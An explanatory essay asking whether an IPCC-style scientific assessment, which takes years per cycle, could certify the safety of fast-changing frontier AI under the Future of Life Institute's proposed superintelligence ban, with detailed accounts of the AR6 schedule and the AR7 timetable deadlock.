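# IPCC assessment timescales and the pace of frontier AI: could a slow scientific assessment certify fast-changing systems?

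## The proposal to lift a superintelligence ban on scientific consensus

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until the public supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Someone would have to determine when scientists agree, and the model people usually have in mind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose member governments commission and approve assessments of climate research. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a full assessment and two to three to complete a shorter special report, while AI companies replace their leading models within months.

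### What the signatories ask for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, wrote and circulated the letter, which launched on 22 October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The letter sets two conditions for lifting the ban: a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and firm support from the public. In June 2026 the counter on FLI's website showed 134,015 signatures. (The letter's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but that is probably an older count.) FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists among the first to sign the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan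 Rice.

The letter names no body that would decide when consensus exists, no method for measuring it and no timetable. FLI didn't need these for its stated aim, which was to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. But paraphrases of the first condition already differ. Hardin describes the ban as lasting until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable". In a poll of US adults that FLI commissioned, 64% wanted superintelligence to wait. Hardin describes them as waiting for scientific agreement that it is safe, while Fortune describes them as waiting until it is provably safe. These tests differ because scientists usually reach agreement without proof, and a researcher might accept a mathematical proof about a model of a system but still have doubts about the system itself.

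Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will be* done safely, which means judging a plan. They could not test a finished superintelligence, because the ban forbids building one. They can test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time (a general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing code to answering questions about chemistry). Superintelligence is measured against human performance, which stays roughly the same, but the frontier moves whenever a more capable model appears. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first international review of the field, written by 96 experts, limited its subject to the most advanced systems "at the time of writing" and future ones that might be more capable still. The consensus would therefore permit superintelligence based on evidence about the frontier models of a particular date.

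Some campaigners define superintelligence as uncontrollable. Miotti's September 2026 opinion piece, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes it as swarms of autonomous systems that "no human can control". By that definition, nobody could truthfully find superintelligence controllable, and the ban would be permanent. FLI's definition covers only performance, so it is at least possible to meet the first condition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, by contrast calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in a comment that Hardin quotes, and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Read that way, the proposal is close to a licensing rule, which would need an office to issue the licences.

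Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI lobbies for a ban, reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation in the United States. Any legislator who wants a ban that can be lifted will have to specify what FLI left out.

### Why the IPCC comes to mind

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. The governments decide which reports to commission. Hundreds of scientists, whom the IPCC does not pay, then assess the published research without running new experiments for the reports. Finally, government delegates review the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists in the room, and the IPCC publishes it only after the delegates approve it.

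That last step explains much of the appeal, because a minister who wants to dismiss an IPCC finding has to explain why her own government's delegates approved it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, recommended periodic UN reports on AI with member states just as deeply involved, arguing that this gives scientific conclusions political legitimacy and makes policymakers more willing to act. There are also few other precedents of that size for a "broad scientific consensus" that governments recognise as one.

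Proposals for an IPCC for AI are older than the Statement. In October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) outlined a panel that would assess and validate the scientific evidence on what AI systems can do. Its seven authors included Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, an article on Mustafa Suleyman's website, makes the same case and calls for "impartial, technically reliable and timely assessments". The IPCC, however, delivers a full report only every six or seven years, which makes it an odd model for timely assessments.

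Carnegie's researchers were more open about this drawback. Their UN reports could come out "over a cycle lasting several years", and they wanted complementary efforts to run alongside because no single one could satisfy every need. They also noted that scientific rigour favours peer-reviewed research, and that this excludes the most current information, which AI companies hold and do not publish. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), lists speed first among the challenges for AI assessments and likewise observes that the IPCC relies mostly on public and academic work. An IPCC for AI could therefore take years to write its reports and base them on research that already trailed the companies' own.

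Two international efforts now do something like the IPCC's job for AI, and both report more often. The International AI Safety Report, which governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, has come out yearly since 2025. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members published a first report in July 2026, and the next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027. The law firm Marks & Clerk described the panel as "an IPCC for AI". Even yearly reports may be too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl said so of the International AI Safety Report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, when they published an early update to it.

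### Assessing and certifying

An assessment reports the state of knowledge, whereas a certification is a formal finding that something meets a stated safety condition, and a legal permission depends on that finding.

A mechanic assesses a car and tells the owner that the front brake pads are about half worn, the tyres are good, and he isn't sure what the noise from the exhaust is. His assessment is useful even though he is unsure about the noise. In Britain, most cars more than three years old also need a yearly roadworthiness test, the MOT, and without a pass the owner may not normally drive on the road. The MOT examiner works through a fixed list and must either pass or fail the car, by a standard that somebody else wrote beforehand.

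The IPCC assesses evidence and does not grant permission. No country needs an IPCC finding before it may burn coal, and where the evidence is poor, the IPCC can give a finding low confidence without having to settle the question. The AI bodies work the same way. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its task as documenting evidence, consensus and disagreements while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the IPCC has long used. Bengio's 96 experts wrote in 2025 that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major", which does not undermine an assessment. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, a polemic from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar distinction between the regular evaluations and forecasts that such a panel would at least provide and the "much stronger role" it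 could also take on.

The signatories of the Statement are asking for more than an assessment, though "consensus" is an assessment term. If the ban ends when there is scientific consensus, whoever reports that consensus is issuing a permit. A finding of "medium confidence, with some disagreement" would not settle the matter, because the ban must either stay or be lifted.

The UN panel compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties test to a common standard before the public relies on them. AI currently has no equivalent, so assurance of its safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", the panel writes. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper from the same month as the Statement, identifies a problem that comes before testing. It finds several mechanisms for producing evidence about AI, a few young ones for summarising it,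 and "a complete void" where there should be one for forming consensus. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, fill this void, drawing on lessons from the IPCC.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that want good evidence before they regulate AI face a timing problem that most writers now call the evidence dilemma. The name seems to come from Bengio's 2025 report, though the idea is a little older. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already warned that a scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged" and that policymakers would have to choose their own level of caution. According to the 2025 report, if governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society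 unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce.

Writing on the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published in January 2025, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. On a test of abstract reasoning, o3 reached a level that Bengio said he had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind, with every risk assessment in the report, that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. The text needed this update within weeks, even though the project moved very fast by the standards of international science.

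In June 2025 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reproduced the passage in full as part of the basis for its advice on state law. The second international report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), changed the emphasis somewhat, warning that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. In July 2026 the UN panel told governments that they need evidence for consequential decisions, but that by the time it exists "it might be too late to make them". The panel's members call the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable".

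UN News (2026) explained the panel's point to a general audience slightly differently, saying that by the time enough data exists, the technology may already have moved on. This is a separate problem from the panel's, in which the evidence is right but the harm has already happened. Evidence could arrive before any harm and still describe systems that nobody uses any more. Warning systems and emergency powers might help when harm comes before the evidence, but they do little when the evidence is out of date, which is the problem that matters more to a certifier.

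A ban that lifts on consensus answers the first problem by letting governments act early, on thin evidence, while developers wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect the industry. Industry profited from doubt then because regulators had to wait for certainty, whereas under the Statement doubt would keep the ban in place. The drawback is that any good superintelligence might have done would arrive later or never. A determined minority of scientists could perhaps also hold up a consensus indefinitely, since nobody has specified how broad it must be.

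The second problem would remain even if scientists agreed. An MOT pass is good for a year because the car on the road is the one the examiner inspected, and brakes wear slowly. A scientific panel on the IPCC's timetable would take years to assess frontier models that change in months. Developers would have replaced those models several times before the panel finished, and the system it was asked to permit would not have existed when it began, so it is unclear what its certificate would cover.

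## How an IPCC assessment spends six to seven years

The IPCC produces one full set of reports in each assessment cycle. The sixth cycle, AR6, began in October 2015, and its last report came out in March 2023. Three working groups of scientists write the main reports. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II covers the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions. A shorter synthesis report then combines their findings. For the Working Group I report, drafting and review by scientists took far longer than negotiation between governments.

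### Choosing the reports and the authors

Governments opened the cycle in Dubrovnik in October 2015 by electing the Bureau, the group of climate experts who run a cycle. Planning for the Working Group I report did not start until May 2017. Bansard, Eni-ibukun and Davenport (2021) list the intervening decisions in *Summary of the 54th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, written for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. In April 2016 governments agreed to produce three special reports, each on a single question, and to update the IPCC's methods for counting emissions. They settled the outlines of these extra reports at sessions in October 2016 and March 2017.

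In May 2017 experts met in Addis Ababa to draft outlines for the main reports, a step the IPCC calls scoping. Governments approved the outlines in Montreal that September. The outline for Working Group I had 12 chapters and a regional atlas.

The IPCC asked governments and observer organisations to nominate authors on 15 September 2017 and gave them six weeks. Working Group I received 996 nominations, 911 of them complete, according to the IPCC's *Report on the selection of Coordinating Lead Authors* (2018). Each Bureau member picked up to five candidates per chapter, and staff looked up the candidates' publications and citation scores. The working group's two co-chairs then drew up a list and revised it several times, balancing expertise against region, gender and earlier IPCC experience. On 30 January 2018, nearly five months after the outline was ready, the group's Bureau members agreed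 on 232 people, about six in ten of them new to the IPCC.

Working Group I's final team had 234 people from 64 countries: 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors, and 36 review editors, who check that authors properly consider reviewers' comments. The working group also credited 615 contributing authors, including 135 of its lead and coordinating lead authors. Across all three working groups, the IPCC (2018) invited 721 of 2,858 candidates.

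### Writing three drafts

The authors took 15 months and two meetings to turn the published research into a first draft. Expert reviewers received it on 29 April 2019 and had eight weeks to comment. They sent 23,462 comments, and IPCC rules require the authors to answer every one in writing.

The authors met again in Toulouse that August and handed in a second draft in January 2020. It went out for review on 2 March. This time the review included a draft of the summary for policymakers, and governments could comment as well as experts. The review was due to close on 26 April, but the Bureau added six weeks because of the pandemic. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2021) recorded 51,387 comments from 1,237 experts and 42 governments. Working Group I had received 31,422 at the same stage of the fifth assessment, AR5.

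*IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) drew responses from 152 of the 234 authors and review editors. Many of those who wrote about the reviews called having to answer every comment a significant burden, and some complained that they had to do it in spreadsheets. One lead author pointed out that so much had changed between the first and second drafts that many replies to the first round were obsolete. Working Group I received 78,007 comments over all its official reviews, nearly 400 for each of the 198 people who wrote the chapters, almost all of whom had other jobs.

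The final draft took another eleven months, from June 2020 to May 2021. The authors were supposed to hold their fourth and last meeting in Santiago in June 2020. Instead, they spread the work over four weeks of online sessions that summer and held the meeting online in February 2021. In between, 151 colleagues read the chapters in an internal review and sent 7,218 more comments that are not in the official total.

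The literature cut-off for Working Group I, the date after which authors could no longer use new studies, was 31 January 2021. The IPCC's schedule of June 2020, its *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021) and the preface of the published report all give that date. A paper had to be accepted by a journal by then, but not necessarily published. The IPCC had moved the cut-off back because of the pandemic. This delayed the report, but the co-chairs noted that it also let in many cutting-edge papers that would otherwise have been too late. The cut-off was 1 September 2021 for Working Group II and 11 October 2021 for Working Group III.

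### Approval line by line

Governments had the final draft for seven weeks, from 3 May to 20 June 2021, and returned 3,158 comments, about 4% of all review comments. The approval session ran from 26 July to 6 August. About 300 delegates took 11 meeting days to go through a summary of some 30 pages, fewer than three pages a day. Because of the pandemic, the session was entirely online for the first time, and it finished less than an hour late.

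Delegates commented on each passage in full session, the authors redrafted it, and smaller groups debated the new version before it came back for approval. Bansard and colleagues recorded this process for the opening finding, which stated that human influence has warmed the climate system. Luxembourg and several other countries wanted to call the human cause unequivocal, but Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed them. The authors offered a stronger sentence, and the delegates replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", where the evidence was unequivocal. Saudi Arabia still objected to the word "unequivocal". Valérie Masson-Delmotte, one of the co-chairs, answered that the sentence was a statement of fact, and Saudi Arabia gave way in return for a small edit. The governments approved a firmer finding than the scientists had drafted.

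The summary came out on 9 August 2021, three days after approval. Editing the full 2,392-page report lasted until the end of April 2022. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2022) attribute part of the delay to the approval sessions of the other two working groups, which kept the same support staff busy.

Working Group II published its report in February 2022 and Working Group III in April. The synthesis report team first met in January 2021, before any working group had finished, but it needed the findings of all three, and governments also approve its summary line by line. The IPCC's *Changes to the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Strategic Planning Schedule* (2021) scheduled approval for around the end of September 2022. Approval came in March 2023, about six months late and 19 months after the Working Group I report.

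### Why the cycles have grown longer

The *Q&A* from Carbon Brief, a climate news site, lists the start and publication dates of every cycle. The months in this table follow from those dates.

| Cycle | Start | First working group report | Synthesis report | Months to first report | Months to synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR1 | Nov 1988 | Jun 1990 | Aug 1990 | 19 | 21 |
| AR2 | Feb 1992 | Oct 1995 | Dec 1995 | 44 | 46 |
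| AR3 | Sep 1997 | Jan 2001 | Sep 2001 | 40 | 48 |
| AR4 | Apr 2002 | Feb 2007 | Nov 2007 | 58 | 67 |
| AR5 | Apr 2008 | Sep 2013 | Nov 2014 | 65 | 79 |
| AR6 | Oct 2015 | Aug 2021 | Mar 2023 | 70 | 89 |

The usual figure of six to seven years fits AR5, but AR6 took almost seven and a half. Carbon Brief notes that IPCC documents attribute the length of AR6 to the pandemic and an unprecedented number of reports, and both clearly mattered. Connors and colleagues count seven reports in AR6, more than in any earlier cycle. According to Hoesung Lee, then the IPCC's chair, as reported by the climate website Skeptical Science, the three special reports alone required IPCC authors to evaluate roughly 20,000 publications and process some 100,000 comments. That is more comments than Working Group I handled for its main report.

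Assessments were already taking longer before AR6, though. AR5 took 31 months longer than AR3, and there was no pandemic in either cycle. One cause is probably that the workload has grown faster than the teams. Between AR5 and AR6, comments on Working Group I's second draft rose by about 60%, while the number of authors and editors the Bureau picked fell from 255 to 232. The climate literature has also grown enormously. Governments have become slower to agree on a timetable, too. They took seven months in the first cycle and 23 in the sixth, and in the seventh they still had not agreed after 33 months.

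The reports within each cycle have also been published further apart over time. In AR1 and AR2, the synthesis came two months after the first working group report. The gap was 14 months in AR5 and 19 in AR6, so half of the ten months that AR6 added to the cycle came after its first working group report was published.

Many climate scientists do not want a faster cycle. When Connors and colleagues asked authors how soon the next Working Group I report should appear, answers ranged from three years to twelve. Overall, the authors preferred to leave time for the next round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so the results can be compared. A report published before the new runs would have less to add. Some wanted an earlier report because policymakers need it, and one suggested replacing the full report with annual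 updates.

### How long a special report takes

A special report might seem a better model for a panel with one question to answer. Special reports have a reputation for taking about two years, though whether they do depends on which date is counted as the start.

In December 2015, the UN climate conference in Paris invited the IPCC to write a report on 1.5°C of global warming. Governments accepted the invitation in April 2016, approved the outline that October, and approved the finished summary in October 2018. The report took 34 months from the invitation, 30 from its acceptance and 24 from the approval of the outline. The 24-month figure leaves out the time governments spent deciding what the report would cover.

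| Special report | Governments agree to it | Outline approved | Summary approved | Months from agreement | Months from outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of 1.5°C | Apr 2016 | Oct 2016 | Oct 2018 | 30 | 24 |
| Land | Apr 2016 | Mar 2017 | Aug 2019 | 40 | 29 |
| Ocean and ice | Apr 2016 | Mar 2017 | Sep 2019 | 41 | 30 |
| Cities | Apr 2016 | mid-2024 | Mar 2027 (planned) | 131 | about 32 |

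The 1.5°C report was the quickest of the four and had a fixed deadline. EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC selects experts for special global warming report* gave the target as September 2018, in time for a round of UN climate talks, and governments approved the report in the first week of October. The land and ocean reports were also large, and took five or six months longer from outline to approval. Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC made easy* (2023) counts 104 authors, 6,981 studies and 31,176 review comments for the ocean report, or about 300 comments per author, not many fewer than in the main assessment.

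The eleven years for the cities report are a misleading measure of speed, because governments decided in 2016 to put it off to the seventh cycle, which began in July 2023. The IPCC also held a research conference on cities in 2018 to fill gaps in the science beforehand. Even so, approval in March 2027 would come about 32 months after the outline, slower than for any AR6 special report, and the pandemic would not explain the difference.

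The IPCC's quickest recent special report took nearly three years from the day it was requested. A government that needed an answer about AI would also measure the wait from the day it asked.

### Scientific time and government time

*Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) describes a core function of the IPCC as creating a consensus that is scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate. Drafting and expert review make the findings reliable. Governments gain a stake in the result by approving the outline, nominating authors and approving the summary. This table splits the 70 months between the start of AR6 and the publication of the Working Group I report, with figures rounded to whole months.

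| Stage | Dates | Months | What it mainly provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing the Bureau, choosing reports | Oct 2015 to May 2017 | 19 | A work programme |
| Scoping and outline approval | May to Sep 2017 | 4 | Government ownership |
| Author nomination and selection | Sep 2017 to Jan 2018 | 5 | Government ownership |
| First draft | Jan 2018 to Apr 2019 | 15 | Scientific quality |
| Expert review | Apr to Jun 2019 | 2 | Scientific quality |
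| Second draft | Jun 2019 to Mar 2020 | 8 | Scientific quality |
| Expert and government review | Mar to Jun 2020 | 3 | Scientific quality |
| Final draft | Jun 2020 to May 2021 | 11 | Scientific quality |
| Government review and approval | May to Aug 2021 | 3 | Government ownership |

The steps meant to ensure scientific quality took 39 months, and those meant to give governments ownership of the assessment took 12. Setting up the cycle and deciding which reports to write took the other 19.

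Some of these labels are debatable. Governments nominate many of the authors, but the Bureau chooses them largely for their expertise, and moving that stage to the scientific side would leave governments with only 7 months. Governments also took part in the review of the second draft, and counting all of it as theirs would give them 15. A critic could go further and charge them with the first 19 months as well, because they chose to commission three special reports before the main ones. That would bring their share to 31 months, still less than the scientists' 39. (The split also hides some government influence inside the scientific stages, since the authors spent part of their last eleven months preparing a summary that delegates could agree on.)

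Connors, who headed the science team in Working Group I's support unit, gave similar durations at a 2023 workshop, putting the whole process at two to four years, excluding final production (Tebboth and Warren, 2023, *UEA Workshop on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*). Working Group I took 51 months from scoping to publication, slightly longer than her upper estimate, during a pandemic. Workshop participants agreed that consensus among governments slows publication. They wanted the IPCC to streamline its procedures where it could but keep final approval by governments with the authors present.

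Jim Skea, who has chaired the IPCC since 2023, also defends the review stages. In an interview with Mivielle (2025), *'We are not in crisis'*, he argued that reports are powerful because they carry both the authority of scientists and the consensus of governments, and that "if we compromise our procedures, we would lose that authority". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has tested the claim. The survey suggests that some of the time adds little, such as the hours spent answering comments on text that no longer exists. But critics would also find it hard to dismiss two rounds of review by more than a thousand outsiders.

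A panel certifying only one thing about AI could skip much of the 89 months because it would have no special reports to write first and no synthesis to write afterwards. Its closest comparisons are the Working Group I report, which took 51 months, and the 1.5°C report, which took 34 months from request to approval. Leaving governments out would save about a year on a report of Working Group I's size, but the scientists would still need more than three years. The panel would also lose the delegates' line-by-line approval, which is a large part of why people want an IPCC for AI.

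## Why governments have not agreed on a faster IPCC timetable

Most governments want the IPCC to work faster in its seventh assessment cycle, AR7, so that its reports can inform the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of countries' progress towards the Paris Agreement's goals. The first stocktake ended at the 2023 UN climate summit in Dubai, and the second is due to end at COP33 in late 2028. In *IPCC input into the second Global Stocktake still on the table* (2025), Climate Analytics, a climate policy institute, argues that the previous assessment, AR6, was vital to the Dubai summit's call to move away from fossil fuels and triple renewable energy. Governments in Dubai asked the IPCC to consider how to align its work with later stocktakes. In December 2026, after almost three years of talks, governments still had not decided whether the main AR7 reports should come out in time for the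 second stocktake.

### The shorter reports that governments turned down

Governments met in Istanbul in January 2024 to choose the reports for AR7. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* article, a planning group offered them three options. The "light" option kept the three working group reports and the synthesis, and added one special report and one report on methods for counting emissions. The "classical" option allowed up to two special reports and two methods reports. The "special report gallery" replaced the three working group reports with about four special reports.

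The planning group expected the gallery to give governments two special reports before the stocktake, put little stress on authors and leave time to involve under-represented communities. But it also expected the gallery to cover the literature much less completely, and nearly all governments wanted the traditional reports. Skea had said soon after his election that the IPCC would produce "lots and lots" of special reports only over his dead body.

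Even the gallery option, a series of special reports, would have been slow. The planning group estimated that a special report takes three to three and a half years and a working group report four. It thought a complete set with a synthesis would take at least about four and a half. Lisa Schipper, a geographer at the University of Bonn, still regretted that the gallery was not chosen, because it would have assessed the science more regularly. Friederike Otto, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, expected that the new reports on physical science and emissions would "not say that much new".

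Governments kept the three working group reports, set the synthesis for late 2029 and allowed one special report, on cities. Skea explained that they had considered either commissioning a second special report for the stocktake or producing all three working group reports quickly enough to inform it. They dropped the second special report, and then a few countries refused the quick timetable.

### Six sessions without a date

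Delegates ran out of time in Sofia that summer. In Hangzhou in February 2025, they agreed on outlines for the three reports and discussed moving some approvals into early 2029, as the IPCC's *Progress with the Timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026) records. They did not agree on dates, although the meeting closed more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025).

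The working group co-chairs proposed a compromise in Lima in October 2025, with longer review periods and two months between approval sessions. Governments including those of Chile and New Zealand accepted it. Saudi Arabia and India asked for 2029 instead, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025). Skea had warned delegates that going year by year was the "worst option", but he settled for authorising the work for 2026 alone.

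He left the timetable off the draft agenda for Bangkok in March 2026 because he saw no sign that governments would change their positions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that delegates spent the first day debating whether to put it back. They restored it but could not agree on how to prepare for the next discussion.

In October 2026, delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed seven timetable options to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), published by the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, lists the dates for these options. COP33 is scheduled for early November 2028.

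| Option | Working Group I (physical science) | Working Group II (effects and adaptation) | Working Group III (cutting emissions) | Reports out before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

The physical science report would appear in April or May 2028 under every option, so governments disagreed only about the timing of the other two working group reports. For the report on cutting emissions, options 1 and 3 are ten months apart. The "accelerated" timetable would bring the working group reports forward, but none of the options would make the cycle much shorter. AR7 began in July 2023, and with a synthesis report in late 2029 it would last about six and a half years, like AR5.

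Skea suspended the Addis Ababa session on 16 October, with the budget also unsettled and some delegates from small states leaving to catch flights. The session resumed online on 1 December and ended early on 4 December. According to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth (2026), governments agreed on a 2027 budget that lets work continue on all the planned reports, but put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on a timetable before the end of 2026, Carbon Brief reports. By that reckoning, governments missed their last chance in December, although the authors are still drafting.

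### Why some governments want until 2029

At the Addis Ababa meeting, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported publishing the second and third working group reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), an Indian news site. China, Kenya and South Africa have also asked for more time.

Governments that oppose a faster timetable mainly cite limited capacity. A country with a handful of climate officials would have to review drafts of three reports almost back to back. In Lima, Kenya called a realistic timetable "a great equalizer" and said that a compressed one does not favour authors from developing countries. South Africa pointed to its limited staff, and China to the difficulty of coordinating reviews across its government. Several of these governments also want enough time for the reports to include more research from the global South.

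There is independent support for this. The IPCC pays for one delegate from each developing country, and only 89 of its 195 members had representatives in Lima. In 2024 the IPCC's own planning group judged that the "light" option left too little time to involve under-represented communities, and Skea described what governments chose as much closer to "light" than to the alternatives. The schedule is also tighter than the last one. The IPCC selected AR7's authors in August 2025, which gives Working Group I 33 months until May 2028. The same group had 40 months in AR6, from the announcement of its authors in April 2018 to approval in August 2021, although that included delays from the pandemic. (The governments that want 2029 nevertheless accept May 2028 for this report.)

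India and Russia also object on grounds of independence. India told the Lima session that the stocktake is extraneous to the IPCC and that no IPCC rule requires meeting its deadline. Russia wants the IPCC's principles to protect the panel's right to work at its own pace. The panel could lose some of its standing as a neutral assessor if it set its schedule by a political summit, though governments have accepted such a deadline before, when they timed the 1.5°C report for a round of climate talks.

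### Why others want 2028 and suspect obstruction

The European Union, small island states, the least developed countries and much of Latin America want all three reports before COP33. After Addis Ababa, nearly 120 of AR7's 664 authors signed an open letter arguing that an assessment cannot serve its purpose if it appears after the decisions it should inform, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*, citing Climate Home News. The delay would affect the reports on adaptation and cutting emissions, where governments have the most to decide.

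The countries with the smallest delegations are mostly on this side, which weakens the claim that they need a later date. São Tomé and Príncipe said in Lima that a longer cycle would put more strain on its government. Joy Pereira, one of Working Group III's co-chairs, warned that authors might drift away if the work dragged on, though she also thought very short gaps between reports would leave them too little time. Sweden noted that a later date means more literature to assess. Climate Analytics argues that dedicated help improves participation, while delay does not. It points out that AR7 is the first assessment in which more than half of the working group authors come from developing countries and economies in transition.

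Some allege deliberate delay. Antigua and Barbuda said in Lima that some interventions seemed aimed "more at delay than progress". One person at the Istanbul meeting told Carbon Brief that Saudi Arabia, China and India had led the resistance there, and that it seemed politically motivated given their positions on cutting emissions. A major oil exporter has an obvious reason to want that report published after the summit.

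The evidence of intent is circumstantial, however. Saudi Arabia and India rejected the Lima compromise, objecting that it still contained overlapping and back-to-back reviews. They were right, as the co-chairs had deliberately overlapped two of the reviews. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya insisted on discussing the timetable and backed a task group to work on it between sessions, but Belgium, Chile, the Netherlands and others rejected the task group.

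The governments that want more time probably do not all have the same reason. At the COP31 summit in November 2026, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia opposed having the reports ready for 2028, while Kenya, backed by China, asked for more time and resources for scientists from developing countries (Europa Press (2026), citing Bloomberg). More funding could meet part of Kenya's request. In Addis Ababa, governments discussed paying for a second delegate from each developing country, but did not adopt the proposal. The IPCC's secretariat estimated that it could raise the cost of completing AR7 by up to a quarter, and the IPCC was already short of money. Zambia suggested that the reports could still be ready for the stocktake if governments avoided overlapping reviews and gave developing countries more support.

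Anjal Prakash, a public policy professor in Pune and a lead author of the cities report, also accepts much of the complaint. He told Down To Earth that the imbalance between rich and poor countries in shaping the IPCC's science "is real and must be fixed through real resources", but that AR7 must still be ready for 2028. *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, presents the problem as a trade-off between the inclusion and rigour that make the IPCC credible and the timeliness that makes it relevant.

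### Earlier attempts to change the cycle

In Bangkok, India said that even if AR7 met the 2028 deadline, no working group report from the next cycle could be ready for the third stocktake in 2033. Stocktakes come every five years and IPCC cycles last longer, so if one cycle's reports are ready for a stocktake, the next cycle's will tend to be late for the following one.

The IPCC has known about this timing problem since at least 2017, during AR6. Bomzan summarises a paper by Skea that lists the three remedies governments considered then: shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an interim update after five, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for the stocktake. A task group examined the options but could not agree on which one to recommend. Governments therefore kept the cycle of five to seven years that they had reaffirmed in 2015, after an earlier review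 of the IPCC's future work.

Each option had a drawback. A five-year cycle would leave little room for delay, because the planning group's minimum for a full set of reports is four and a half years. A ten-year cycle would put complete assessments further apart, and extra special reports would add to a workload that authors already found too heavy in AR6. India now wants to fix the cycle at seven years.

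### How a few governments can cause delay

The IPCC tries to make decisions by consensus. In Bangkok, India argued that this means the number of countries for or against a position does not matter. Most governments preferred 2028 in Istanbul and again in Lima, but a minority could still block it. Saudi Arabia and India asked in Bangkok for consensus on all decisions, and Saudi Arabia specified procedural ones, which suggests that the present rules leave some room for a vote. But Skea has postponed the timetable decision whenever consensus has failed.

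Delay favours governments that want a later date, because the early dates become harder to meet while a later one stays available. A government that prefers 2029 can get most of what it wants by declining each proposal. Governments that want an early date therefore have to make concessions to get any decision. By October 2026 it no longer looked feasible to publish all three reports before June 2028, when the stocktake's technical phase is due to end. The co-chairs first proposed approving the emissions report in July or August 2028, then in September, and a February 2029 option appeared in Addis Ababa.

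The stocktake gave some governments an interest in the date, and the need for consensus let them hold up agreement. Consensus alone does not explain the deadlock, because governments agreed on a timetable in each of the six earlier cycles, and Antigua and Barbuda described this as normally a procedural matter. The scientific work has not stopped, since governments approved money for 2026 and 2027. But each yearly budget is another decision that one government can hold up, and Saudi Arabia warned in Bangkok that deferring the timetable could put the budget at risk.

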